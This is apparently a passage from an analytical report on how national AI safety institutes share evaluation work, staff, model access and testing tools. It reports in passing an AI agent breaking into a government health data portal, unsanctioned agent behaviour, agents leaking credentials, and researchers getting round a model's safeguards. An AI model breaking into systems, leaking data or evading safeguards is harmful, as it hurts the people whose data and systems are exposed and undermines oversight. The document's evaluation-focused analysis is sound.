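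The analysis of the cyber tests is the hardest part to attribute. Analysts found that the instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten attempts. The analysts traced at least one failure to the closed test environment, where the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Error messages pointed to such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's, though a better agent might have got round them.

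UK AISI names Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office as the members that analysed the transcripts, so any of them may have found these faults. But Seah and colleagues don't say who found what. One member could have found all the faults while the other four did routine counting, or all five could have found some.

### Why seventy names don't settle it

Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors without giving their roles or employers. Neither the list nor the order of the names shows who built the simulated tools, who graded one language or who arranged the meetings. A reader can recognise some people from other publications and learn where they work, but not what they did in the test.

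Accounts of who led the exercise also differ. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Japan, Britain and Singapore as leaders, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain. Australia's version may reflect an older arrangement, since Korea AISI listed the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the Network's joint testing in November 2024. A member can evidently help lead a programme without leading a particular test.

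A long list of contributors doesn't guarantee that many people checked the result. In the detailed cyber analysis, Model E's performance falls as the temperature rises and Model F's doesn't. The recommendations at the end reverse the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the reversal. Three parts of the analysis support the finding about Model E, so someone probably swapped the names when writing the conclusions. An institute that read only the summary would be misled about which model to adjust. Each contributor may have checked their own part and assumed that others had checked the rest.

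A short statement of who designed, coded, ran and checked each part would solve most of this. Without one, the best evidence is what an institute does next. In June 2026, South Korea and Singapore published a joint study of whether agents leak data during routine office work, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) say in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the idea came from problems in the third exercise, to which all four Korean authors had contributed.

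This time each institute built its own system for running the tests. They agreed on 12 tasks and the main features of the agents, but wrote the environments separately to see whether that changed the findings. They also simulated the user in different ways. In South Korea's version, the agent called the simulated user as a tool, while in Singapore's the two took turns. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and fully safe on every task.

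The study also corrected weaknesses in the earlier test. The evaluators scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task. For example, they asked the judge model whether an agent had put a password or key in an email, and avoided vaguer questions about "sensitive information". If an agent never sent the email, they marked the safety question as not applicable and counted these cases, so that an agent couldn't look safe merely by failing to do the task.

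Baek and colleagues credit all eight authors equally, so the author list again doesn't show who did which work. The separate systems are better evidence. South Korea's institute mostly translated, graded and varied a test that Singapore ran in 2025. A year later, its staff had built and run their own. They still chose the tasks with Singapore, and they may have had much of the skill before the joint exercises began.

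## Have secondments and partnership agreements moved people and skills?

South Korea's evaluators translated and graded Singapore's tests in 2025, and a year later they ran tests on a system of their own. Staff can also gain such skills by working temporarily at a partner institute, and several governments have mentioned staff exchanges in agreements since 2024. The strongest commitment is only to make exchanges easier, and it is unclear whether any staff have taken part in one. Institutes have borrowed people much more openly from laboratories, universities and companies in their own countries.

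### From exploring exchanges to announcing them

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes "intend to" take several steps, including to "explore personnel exchanges". They could do this without exchanging any staff. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament repeated the cautious wording.

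The announcements made staff exchanges sound more settled than the summary of the memorandum does. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges" in a subheading, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote on its website that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers". The summary specifies at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model but doesn't say how many staff would be exchanged. It covers only the memorandum's key elements, so the full text may contain more.

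Britain and Canada came closer to committing themselves to exchange staff. In the *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), which the UK government published in May, they wrote that they "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". They could meet that commitment by setting up a scheme that nobody used. On the web page introducing the document, the UK government called this "a new secondments initiative". They made a more definite promise about computing, which was that the British institute would share its priority access to the UK's public AI computing with the Canadian institute for their joint research. Canada had not yet announced the details of its institute, and the two governments planned to work towards a fuller memorandum.

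Australia and Canada published the full text of their memorandum in March 2026. Cooperation under the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) "may include" efforts to "facilitate exchanges of talent", both between the institutes and between non-governmental organisations. The memorandum isn't legally binding and provides no money. Each side pays its own costs, so an institute would have to fund any engineer it sent abroad from its existing budget. The memorandum also doesn't authorise sharing classified information, so a visitor would probably need separate permission to work on tests that rely on secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. The two departments gave themselves 180 days to write a joint work plan, which was due around the start of September 2026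 if the memorandum took effect on the day they published it. The plan could specify how many people will take part in exchanges and when.

In May 2026, Britain and Australia gave different accounts of a memorandum they had just agreed. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* said it would "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) listed shared information, joint research and support for the Network, but not staff exchanges. It also described the Australian institute as "currently being established". An institute at that stage may have few people to spare and no settled team for a British visitor to join.

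When South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024, the country planned memorandums with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, and hoped to exchange technology, personnel and policies with them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported that the Canadian and Korean institutes had signed theirs by July 2026.

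Other agreements concern knowledge more than people. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists research, global norms, information sharing and testing as the main areas of cooperation. Singapore's arrangement with the EU, from the same month, may include "expert information exchange" with partners such as universities, according to GovInsider's *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance AI safety*. Britain and Germany, which is outside the Network, agreed in June 2026 to "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise", according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. That wording could cover anything from year-long staff placements to video calls.

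The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, signed in June 2026, promises deeper cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes through the Network, but no exchange of their staff. On the same day, the countries' research funding agencies signed a separate memorandum covering science in general, which they expected to promote "researcher exchange", according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (2026).

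France had no institute in February 2024, so the British institute formed a partnership with Inria, France's national computer science laboratory. The UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024) mentions no staff exchange between the two. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Joint declaration between France and UK* (2024), a general declaration on science that ministers endorsed the same day, lists "mobility, visits and delegations" among the activities that cooperation "may include". A French evaluator could perhaps go to London under either the partnership or the declaration, but neither the Japanese nor the French arrangement reserves a place for one.

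### Who has gone where

The AI Security Institute announced partnerships with American, French, Canadian, Australian and German bodies on its blog between 2024 and 2026. None of the blog's headlines or summaries mentions anyone who moved between them. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because governments rarely announce the secondment of one engineer. Annual reports, answers to parliamentary questions and staff biographies are more likely to record a secondment, its length and what the person did afterwards.

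Shorter visits are easier to document. The US State Department organised a workshop at the Korea AI Safety Institute's offices in Pangyo from 26 to 29 January 2026 (Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026). About 30 of the institute's researchers met 11 American visitors from the State Department, CAISI and two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest. They discussed how AI could help people make or spread chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, focusing mostly on biology. The workshop followed one at Livermore in August 2025.

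The visitors shared the kind of knowledge that a small institute finds hardest to get with about 30 people at once, whereas a secondment mainly teaches one person. But four days is hardly enough time to design a test, run it and work out why it failed.

In May 2024, Britain announced a San Francisco office, partly to work closely with the US institute. An office is more expensive than secondments, but staff who live nearby can meet their American counterparts for years without either side arranging an exchange.

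### Staff on loan at home

Even the largest institute borrows staff. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised a London post as a loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months. In the British civil service, a loan usually brings in someone from another department, and a secondment brings in someone from outside government. The post paid between £85,000 and £135,000, about half of it as an allowance on top of the basic salary. The Asia Business Daily reported that salaries at the institute reached 200 million won, roughly £110,000 at the time, and that this made it easier to hire good people. An institute that can't pay such an allowance has more reason to look for researchers whose salaries another employer already pays.

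The Korea AI Safety Institute opened with eight people on loan from ETRI, the government-funded electronics laboratory that houses it. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, and attendance at the 2026 workshop suggests that it reached that number. Its *AISI Career* page also sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. Borrowing staff let the institute open before it had hired a full team, though The Asia Business Daily reported that it was short of people for international cooperation and thorough safety work.

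The Korean institute also launched a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies on its opening day, and each member presented what it could contribute. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reported that the institute expected a much larger budget in 2026 and would spend it on more testing capacity and closer partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests for AI models.

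This growth at home may explain South Korea's progress in testing agents better than any exchange does. The institute had a team of researchers who could compare notes between joint tests, and the laboratory behind it could lend it more researchers. The effect of this growth is hard to separate from what the team learned by working with Singapore, because both happened in the same two years.

Australia spread the work more widely. Besides Data61 and the University of New South Wales, the government drew on three organisations for the second joint test. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, these were the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit, and two companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The government could use specialists it would have struggled to hire, but they had other work to return to. The report on the third test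 doesn't list its contributors' employers, so it is unclear whether the same people took part again.

In France and Singapore, existing laboratories supplied the core of the institute. CSIS reported that Inria and LNE, the French metrology laboratory, announced a joint programme in May 2024 to develop ways of testing general-purpose models, before France had named an institute. It is debatable whether such laboratories' researchers count as borrowed staff, since they may work in the same place as before while their employer takes on a new title.

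Canada's memorandum with Australia lists Alexandra Dostal as both executive director of Canada's institute and senior assistant deputy minister at the department for innovation. A director with both jobs can take test results straight to the officials who might act on them, but has less time for the tests.

A government has more control over staff borrowed from a domestic laboratory than over staff borrowed from London. It usually funds the laboratory, can ask for the same people again, and keeps their skills in the country if the institute closes. The institute itself is less secure, because a laboratory such as ETRI or Data61 may want its best people back for other projects, even in the middle of a test.

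### What a secondee learns, and how an institute loses it

An engineer can download Inspect and its manuals in an afternoon, but learning when to distrust a score takes much longer. In the agent test, some failures came from a misnamed file or from the closed test environment. Someone who has seen several such cases will check the environment early, while a newcomer may conclude from the failure that the agent is harmless. Experienced evaluators find it hard to write this judgement down as rules. A secondee learns it by reading transcripts with them, guessing what went wrong and hearing why the guess is mistaken. She also sees abandoned tests that her hosts may never publish, and learns whom to call when a similar problem comes up at home.

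The published wording does not specify which institute sends staff and which hosts them, and the direction matters. Suppose a British engineer spends six months in Nairobi building tests of mobile-money fraud. Kenya gets the tests quickly, but if she did the difficult parts alone, nobody there can repair them after she leaves. A Kenyan engineer who spends the same six months in London produces nothing for Nairobi while there, but may come back able to build the next test.

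How much a small team loses by sending someone away depends heavily on what happens afterwards. For example, a hypothetical team of six might lose 12 months of work by sending one engineer abroad for a year, but she might return able to do 20 per cent more than before.

| After her return | Extra work per month | Time to recover the 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches nobody | 0.2 months | 60 months |
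| All six improve by 20 per cent | 1.2 months | 10 months |
| She teaches nobody and leaves after a year | 0.2 months, then none | Never; the team recovers 2.4 months |

The sum assumes that colleagues improve at once and counts only the amount of work. If she came back able to run a kind of test that nobody in the country could run before, the year might be worth it even if she taught nobody. Still, the gap between 60 months and 10 shows how much the result depends on the other five. An institute with no team gets the result in the first row at best. Cohen and Levinthal's warning about gatekeepers also applies, because colleagues with no background in testing will struggle to follow what she learned.

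A seconded engineer may also leave her home institute. A year at the British institute makes her more attractive to AI companies and to the British institute itself, which can probably pay her more. Institutes could lower the risk of losing her skills by sending two people together, or by agreeing that a secondee will repeat one of the host's tests with her colleagues soon after she returns. If they could run it without help from the British institute, her home institute would have evidence that she had brought the skill back.

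## Can smaller institutes test models before release?

Even an institute whose staff have learned to run difficult tests in London needs pre-release access to test a closed model that is not yet on sale. Pre-release access is a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. The British institute gets this access through voluntary agreements, but in September 2026 it failed to get it for one of the most powerful models. Some governments with smaller institutes had gained access to an earlier version of that model in June, but they wanted to use it to protect computer systems. Ten days later, the US government barred foreigners from accessing the newest version.

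### Why access is harder to share than software

A government that has downloaded Inspect keeps its copy whatever Britain decides later. But developers usually run closed models on their own computers and give users access over the internet, so they can cut off a user at any time, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out. An institute with permission to test such a model can't lend it to a partner, because it never holds a copy.

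An access agreement may forbid the institute to discuss its results with anyone else, because developers have commercial reasons to keep an unreleased product secret and a detailed account of how testers got past its safeguards would help criminals. CSIS warned in 2024 that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models, and advised the Network to start with a few projects it could realistically finish.

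American export law created another obstacle in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the claim that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it was novel.

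On that reading, Anthropic would have needed a licence before an Australian evaluator seconded to CAISI could test Mythos in Washington. A second letter two weeks later exempted selected partners and their foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but the exemption may not cover secondees, who often remain employees of the institute that sent them.

### Voluntary agreements and a European law

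Britain's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute cannot force a developer to grant access.

The American arrangement is also voluntary, but it gives the US government access first. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this from 90 days, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that other "trusted partners" get access only after the government, and that the threshold for which models the order covers is classified. An institute abroad therefore can't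 be sure which models it will have to wait for.

Even a short queue of institutes can use up the time available for testing before release. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and the American review takes 20 days. If Britain then uses the remaining 10 days for its own tests, the next institute in line gets the model on the same day as the public.

The EU is the only member of the Network with a legal right to access models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the model may pose serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer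 that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

They don't amount to a general right to test models before release. The Act covers models that developers place on the European market, so it gives the Office little power over a model that only American organisations can use. The Act also can't exempt an American company from American export controls. Solicitors Journal expected the June restrictions to strengthen support in Brussels for the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to strategically important AI.

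### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software weaknesses that the company at first gave it only to about 50 organisations managing critical infrastructure, to let them repair their systems. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected on security grounds. Some officials also feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's use of the model, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

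On 2 June the company nevertheless extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Japan's finance minister said these included her government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). According to the Australian publication Information Age, Australia's cyber defenders also gained access, and the Financial Times listed France and South Korea among the other countries that would get it. The EU received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiations.

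These cases don't show that any smaller institute tested Mythos. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) describes the purpose in Japan as strengthening cyber defences. A bank that uses Mythos for defence looks for holes in its own software, while an evaluator would test how much the model helps an attacker with little training, or whether it attacks computers that its user never mentioned. The two kinds of work overlap, and a national institute could learn a good deal from its country's cyber defenders if they were allowed to talk to it. Japan's institute or any of the others may also have an unpublished agreement with a developer.

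The access soon proved unreliable. Anthropic had just launched two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter with stronger safeguards for general use. An American company then told officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, and the Commerce Department sent its letter on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the reported technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that it had trained a new filter to block the technique.

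Chatham House reports that the EU lost its access to Mythos within days of the offer. It is less clear whether Japan and Australia kept the older preview version they had received. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions.

OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to partners the US government had approved, after a request from the administration (Fortune, 2026). A foreign institute could therefore have to wait for American approval even when the developer was willing to give it access.

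The episode worried members of the Network, who met in Seoul in July. Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates wanted the US government to share relevant information before taking similar action again. Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's institute, also feared that tighter American and Chinese controls would put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

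### Britain loses a model

The British institute had the same problem on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model.

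Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to British testers until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Perhaps the Americans had already tested Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

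There is a reasonable case for the American position. A model that finds weaknesses in software could find them in American government systems, and the White House wanted time to secure those systems before sharing the model, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes doesn't make the US better prepared for a global crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need. This objection is stronger against a long ban than against a review of a few weeks, though even a short review can take up all the time before a launch.

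Governments may have to deal with the damage a model causes whether or not their own institutes could test it. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

By October the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. He also warned that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

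Britain had unusual means of persuasion. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan mentioned talks with the US government, meetings at the UN and a gathering of leading AI developers that the King held at a Scottish country house. Britain could also offer developers the work of a large technical staff. A smaller institute has less to offer in return for access, and its government may have less influence in Washington.

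### Testing what is already available

The joint tests gave smaller institutes practice in developing testing methods. Even the exercise on agents, which included a closed model, was meant to improve those methods. Nobody had to negotiate with a developer for an unreleased model or advise a minister before a launch date, so the tests gave institutes no practice in these parts of pre-release work.

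An institute can test open-weight models without permission, and can also examine their internal workings and check whether retraining removes their safeguards. These tests give evaluators practice they can use if a developer later lets them test a closed model.

Open-weight models are a poorer guide to the most advanced closed ones. Solicitors Journal notes that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving on benchmarks and often beat larger closed models. But an open model can match a closed one on school maths and still be far worse at hacking, so a government needs a separate estimate of the gap for each risk it cares about.

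Suppose open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill six months after closed ones. An institute that tests only open models will discover this skill when anyone can already download a model that has it. A partner that tested the closed model could have warned the institute six months earlier, giving hospitals and banks time to repair their systems. If the gap were one month, tests of the open model would be a better guide to the closed one, but even a prompt warning would leave little time to prepare.

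The institute can also pay to use a closed model once it is on the market. It then tests the model together with the developer's safeguards, which can complicate the results. For example, when Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A test program that ignored the notice would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. The filter was new in July, so earlier scores might no longer apply.

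For some decisions, the public version is the right one to test. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for its hospitals needs to know how the product behaves with its safeguards on. But a ministry preparing for cyberattacks also needs to know what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

### Secrets and computing budgets

An institute with access to a model may still lack good test questions, because tests for the most serious risks may draw on classified knowledge. If a partner removes the classified parts of a test before sharing it, the test becomes less informative.

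Private test sets are also hard to share because each additional institute that holds the questions makes a leak more likely. Sending the questions to a closed model reveals them to its developer, unless the parties agree on safeguards. A partner may therefore prefer to run the test itself and share only the scores.

Computing costs can rise quickly with the difficulty of the tasks. The limits in the joint cyber test allowed each model nearly 3 billion tokens in total. Using all of them would cost about $30,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If a more capable agent could use 40 times as many, the maximum would rise to $1.19 million for a single model, about an eighth of a typical smaller institute's annual budget in 2024.

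Money can't always solve the problem. Frontier models usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre, and a developer short of computing power has to decide whose requests to serve. The White House's worry about Mythos suggests that foreign testers may have to compete with the US government for a developer's computing power as well as its permission.

### When a partner tells them the result

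A smaller institute might not need to repeat these tests if a trusted partner can share the results. Ten institutes running the same hacking test would learn little more than two running it carefully, and a developer is more likely to trust two institutes than ten with an unreleased model. The partner could describe how dangerous the model is without passing on the model or the secret test questions. Medicines regulators already rely on one another's assessments in a similar way.

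How much the smaller institute can do with the result depends on what it receives:

| What the partner sends | What the smaller institute can do with it |
|---|---|
| A verdict, such as "no serious concern" | Pass it on to ministers, with no way to check it |
| Scores and the test protocol | See whether the test covers its own question, and run comparable tests on open-weight models |
| Transcripts with dangerous details removed | Look for errors in scoring and failures caused by the test environment |
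| Answers to questions the smaller institute wrote | Examine a national risk that the partner hadn't studied |

The last arrangement would suit Kenya well. Britain could run Kenya's fraud tasks on an unreleased model if the developer agreed. But a score alone wouldn't be enough, because the judge models' grades in the joint test often differed from those of Kenyan graders. Kenyans would need to read the agent's transcripts, and the developer would have to let Britain share them.

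Britain publishes some findings, which any government can read. ITPro, for example, mentions a blog post by the institute about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5. Published findings are less useful as an early warning if they appear after the launch, and they have to leave out anything that would help an attacker.

Private sharing is harder to assess. The delegates' request in Seoul suggests that the US government wasn't giving them information early enough, at least about restrictions on access, but it doesn't show whether institutes share test results in confidence. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of the institute to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That could mean anything from training courses to running another country's tests on unreleased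 models.

A smaller institute that relies on British results also relies on Britain's access to American models. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Britain had no test results of its own to share.

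## What happens when a partner changes course or a shared tool is wrong?

Larger partners had also changed their priorities before the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the US institute became CAISI that June. In December the Network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. These changes were partly a test of how much the smaller members depend on the larger ones.

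### What changed besides the names

CAISI's work moved furthest from the original plan. Its new tasks included assessing American and "adversary" AI systems, testing for capabilities that threaten national security, and studying international competition in AI, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. It stayed in the Network, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said it took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would advocate for US interests there. Other members may share some of these aims, but they can't count on CAISI to work on a problem that matters only to them.

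Old work can continue under a new name. NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. One of the consortium's six task groups still deals with chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The Network's own topics have narrowed. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reported that the Network planned in 2024 to work on the risks of synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), testing foundation models, and risk assessment. Since December 2025 its published work has been almost entirely about how to measure what models can do.

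Risk assessment is now less settled than it seemed. Members agreed on a shared scientific basis for it at their first meeting, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how what is measured could lead to harm. Without a risk model, a minister who learns that an AI model solved 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks has little idea what could happen to a hospital. But one of the document's eight areas of agreement was that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, which is the smaller members' main strength.

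At its launch, the Network announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. It mentioned no new research money in its announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. Members kept meeting, on average every four months. Of their six meetings between November 2024 and July 2026, three took place in or after the month of the renaming.

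### No published joint test since the third

Joint tests changed more than meetings did. The Network presented results from three tests between November 2024 and July 2025, but there is no public record of a fourth. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the Network's meetings up to February 2026 but doesn't mention another test. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a list of its international activities up to May 2026, doesn't mention one either, and neither does the AI Security Institute's account of the July meeting in Seoul. Members may have started one without announcing it. The renaming probably didn't cause the gap, which began five months earlier.

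After Seoul, members planned to agree on more best practices, especially for testing agents. That work takes different skills from joint testing. Canada, France and Singapore could write good articles about evaluation without running a model, but the joint tests had required Kenya to turn local frauds into tasks and Australia to get British and American code working on its own systems.

Some members found other ways to practise. South Korea and Singapore ran their study of data leaks as a pair. Japan AISI reports that it took part in Singapore's red teaming challenge in January 2026 and invited Japanese security companies to join. These arrangements suit institutes that already have a willing partner, and those without one may miss the Network's joint tests more.

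### Where was the United States?

The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot but is not listed as a participant in the next two exercises. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists its other nine members as participants in the second, and the AI Security Institute lists the same nine for the third.

It still had some link to both. The Network's summary of the second exercise credits it with input on the cyber strand. In the third, the evaluators used CAISI's version of the Cybench hacking tests, but Seah and colleagues link to this code in a public repository, so the others could have used it without help from American staff.

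No published account explains why the United States is not on the lists, but the timing suggests a partial explanation. A new administration took office in January 2025, and by early February the US institute had no director and an unclear future, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*. None of its staff were due to join the American delegation to Paris, even though the United States chaired the Network. Unnamed sources said this was probably because the Commerce Department was still in transition. The institute would have found it hard to promise engineers for a joint test at that point. The transition is less likely to explain the US absence from the third exercise, which ran from April to July, although the government was reorganising the institute for part of that time.

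The other nine members completed both exercises, and Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise as the largest the Network had run. Britain and Singapore could lead the joint tests, so the tests didn't depend on American staff. They did benefit from American code, which remained available because CAISI had already published it. When a partner withdraws, the others lose its staff and future repairs but can keep whatever it has made public.

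The United States also kept its influence over testing methods. CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the Network based its first guidance on NIST's draft. A partner can therefore shape the rules other institutes follow even if it does little of the joint testing.

A British withdrawal would be harder for the Network to cope with. Japan AISI estimated in March 2026 that UK AISI had about 200 staff, compared with about 60 each at the US institute and the EU AI Office. Japan AISI itself had about 30, including part-timers. Britain also maintains Inspect and coordinates the Network. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* quotes UK AISI's interim director as promising to focus on supporting partners, but a later government could choose differently. UK AISI said Britain had the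 coordinator's role "in 2026" and didn't say who would have it afterwards.

Japan's institute has begun to make its own arrangements with developers, signing memorandums of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. Its annual report also lists the ability to carry out evaluations itself among its aims. The institute describes the Anthropic memorandum only as cooperation towards a trustworthy AI ecosystem, so it is unclear whether either agreement includes pre-release access. Such agreements could make Japan less dependent on Britain, though not on American policy, which can change within weeks. Washington had dropped its September request about British testers by 11 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

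### How one fault reaches every result

Governments usually notice when a partner changes its policy, but they may not notice a fault in a shared tool. If every institute uses the same program and public questions, a mistake in a scoring rule, prompt or default setting makes all their results wrong in the same way, so the results still agree.

For example, a task in the third joint test misnamed a file. The task came from Intercode, a public benchmark, so every institute that used it unchanged gave its agents the same wrong instruction. Comparing the institutes' scores would not have revealed the mistake, which showed up in the agents' logs as an error message about a missing file.

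That fault caused only 4 of one agent's 790 attempts at Intercode tasks to fail, which lowered the agent's success rate by about half a percentage point. Problems with the test environment may have had a larger effect. A language model searched the logs and flagged failures to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that agents usually failed, but in very few of the easier ones. Some tasks may therefore have looked hard because the sandbox blocked internet access, or agents may have tried more websites when they were stuck. Seah and colleagues warned that such faults may have made the agents look less capable than they were, though they noted that the log search made mistakes.

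Default settings can mislead evaluators too. In the same test, Model F's settings limited each token to the 64 most likely options, and a second limit excluded the least likely of those. This may be why temperature barely affected it. Model E had neither restriction. If every institute had tested only Model F with these settings, they might all have concluded that temperature doesn't matter for it.

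Suppose that an institute's program has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes it report a dangerous model as safe. Assume that it never makes the opposite mistake, and that the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe before the test. If the program reports "safe", the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 per cent. The table shows what happens when more institutes report the same result.

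| Institutes that report "safe" | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| One, with its own program | 9% |
| Two, with programs whose faults are unrelated | 1% |
| Ten, all with the same program | 9% |
| Ten, with a shared program that has only a 2% chance of the fault | 2% |
| The same ten, and one more with a separate program | 0.2% |

Ten institutes using the same program provide no more assurance about this fault than one. A second program reduces the risk only if its faults are unrelated to the first's. If evaluators had run the same Intercode task on Inspect and Moonshot, both would have passed along the wrong file name.

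### The case for common tools

The fourth row of the table shows the advantage of a shared tool. If ten institutes use and examine the same program, they should find more of its faults than each would find in a program of its own, and one repair can help them all. Inspect's logs also have a common format, so an evaluator in Seoul can more easily check a test run in London.

Using separate methods also has drawbacks. The pilot teams had to explain differences in scores that had nothing to do with the model, though doing so led them to a real scoring fault. The third exercise had less protection against such faults because its two strands used different programs, and neither was used to check the other's results.

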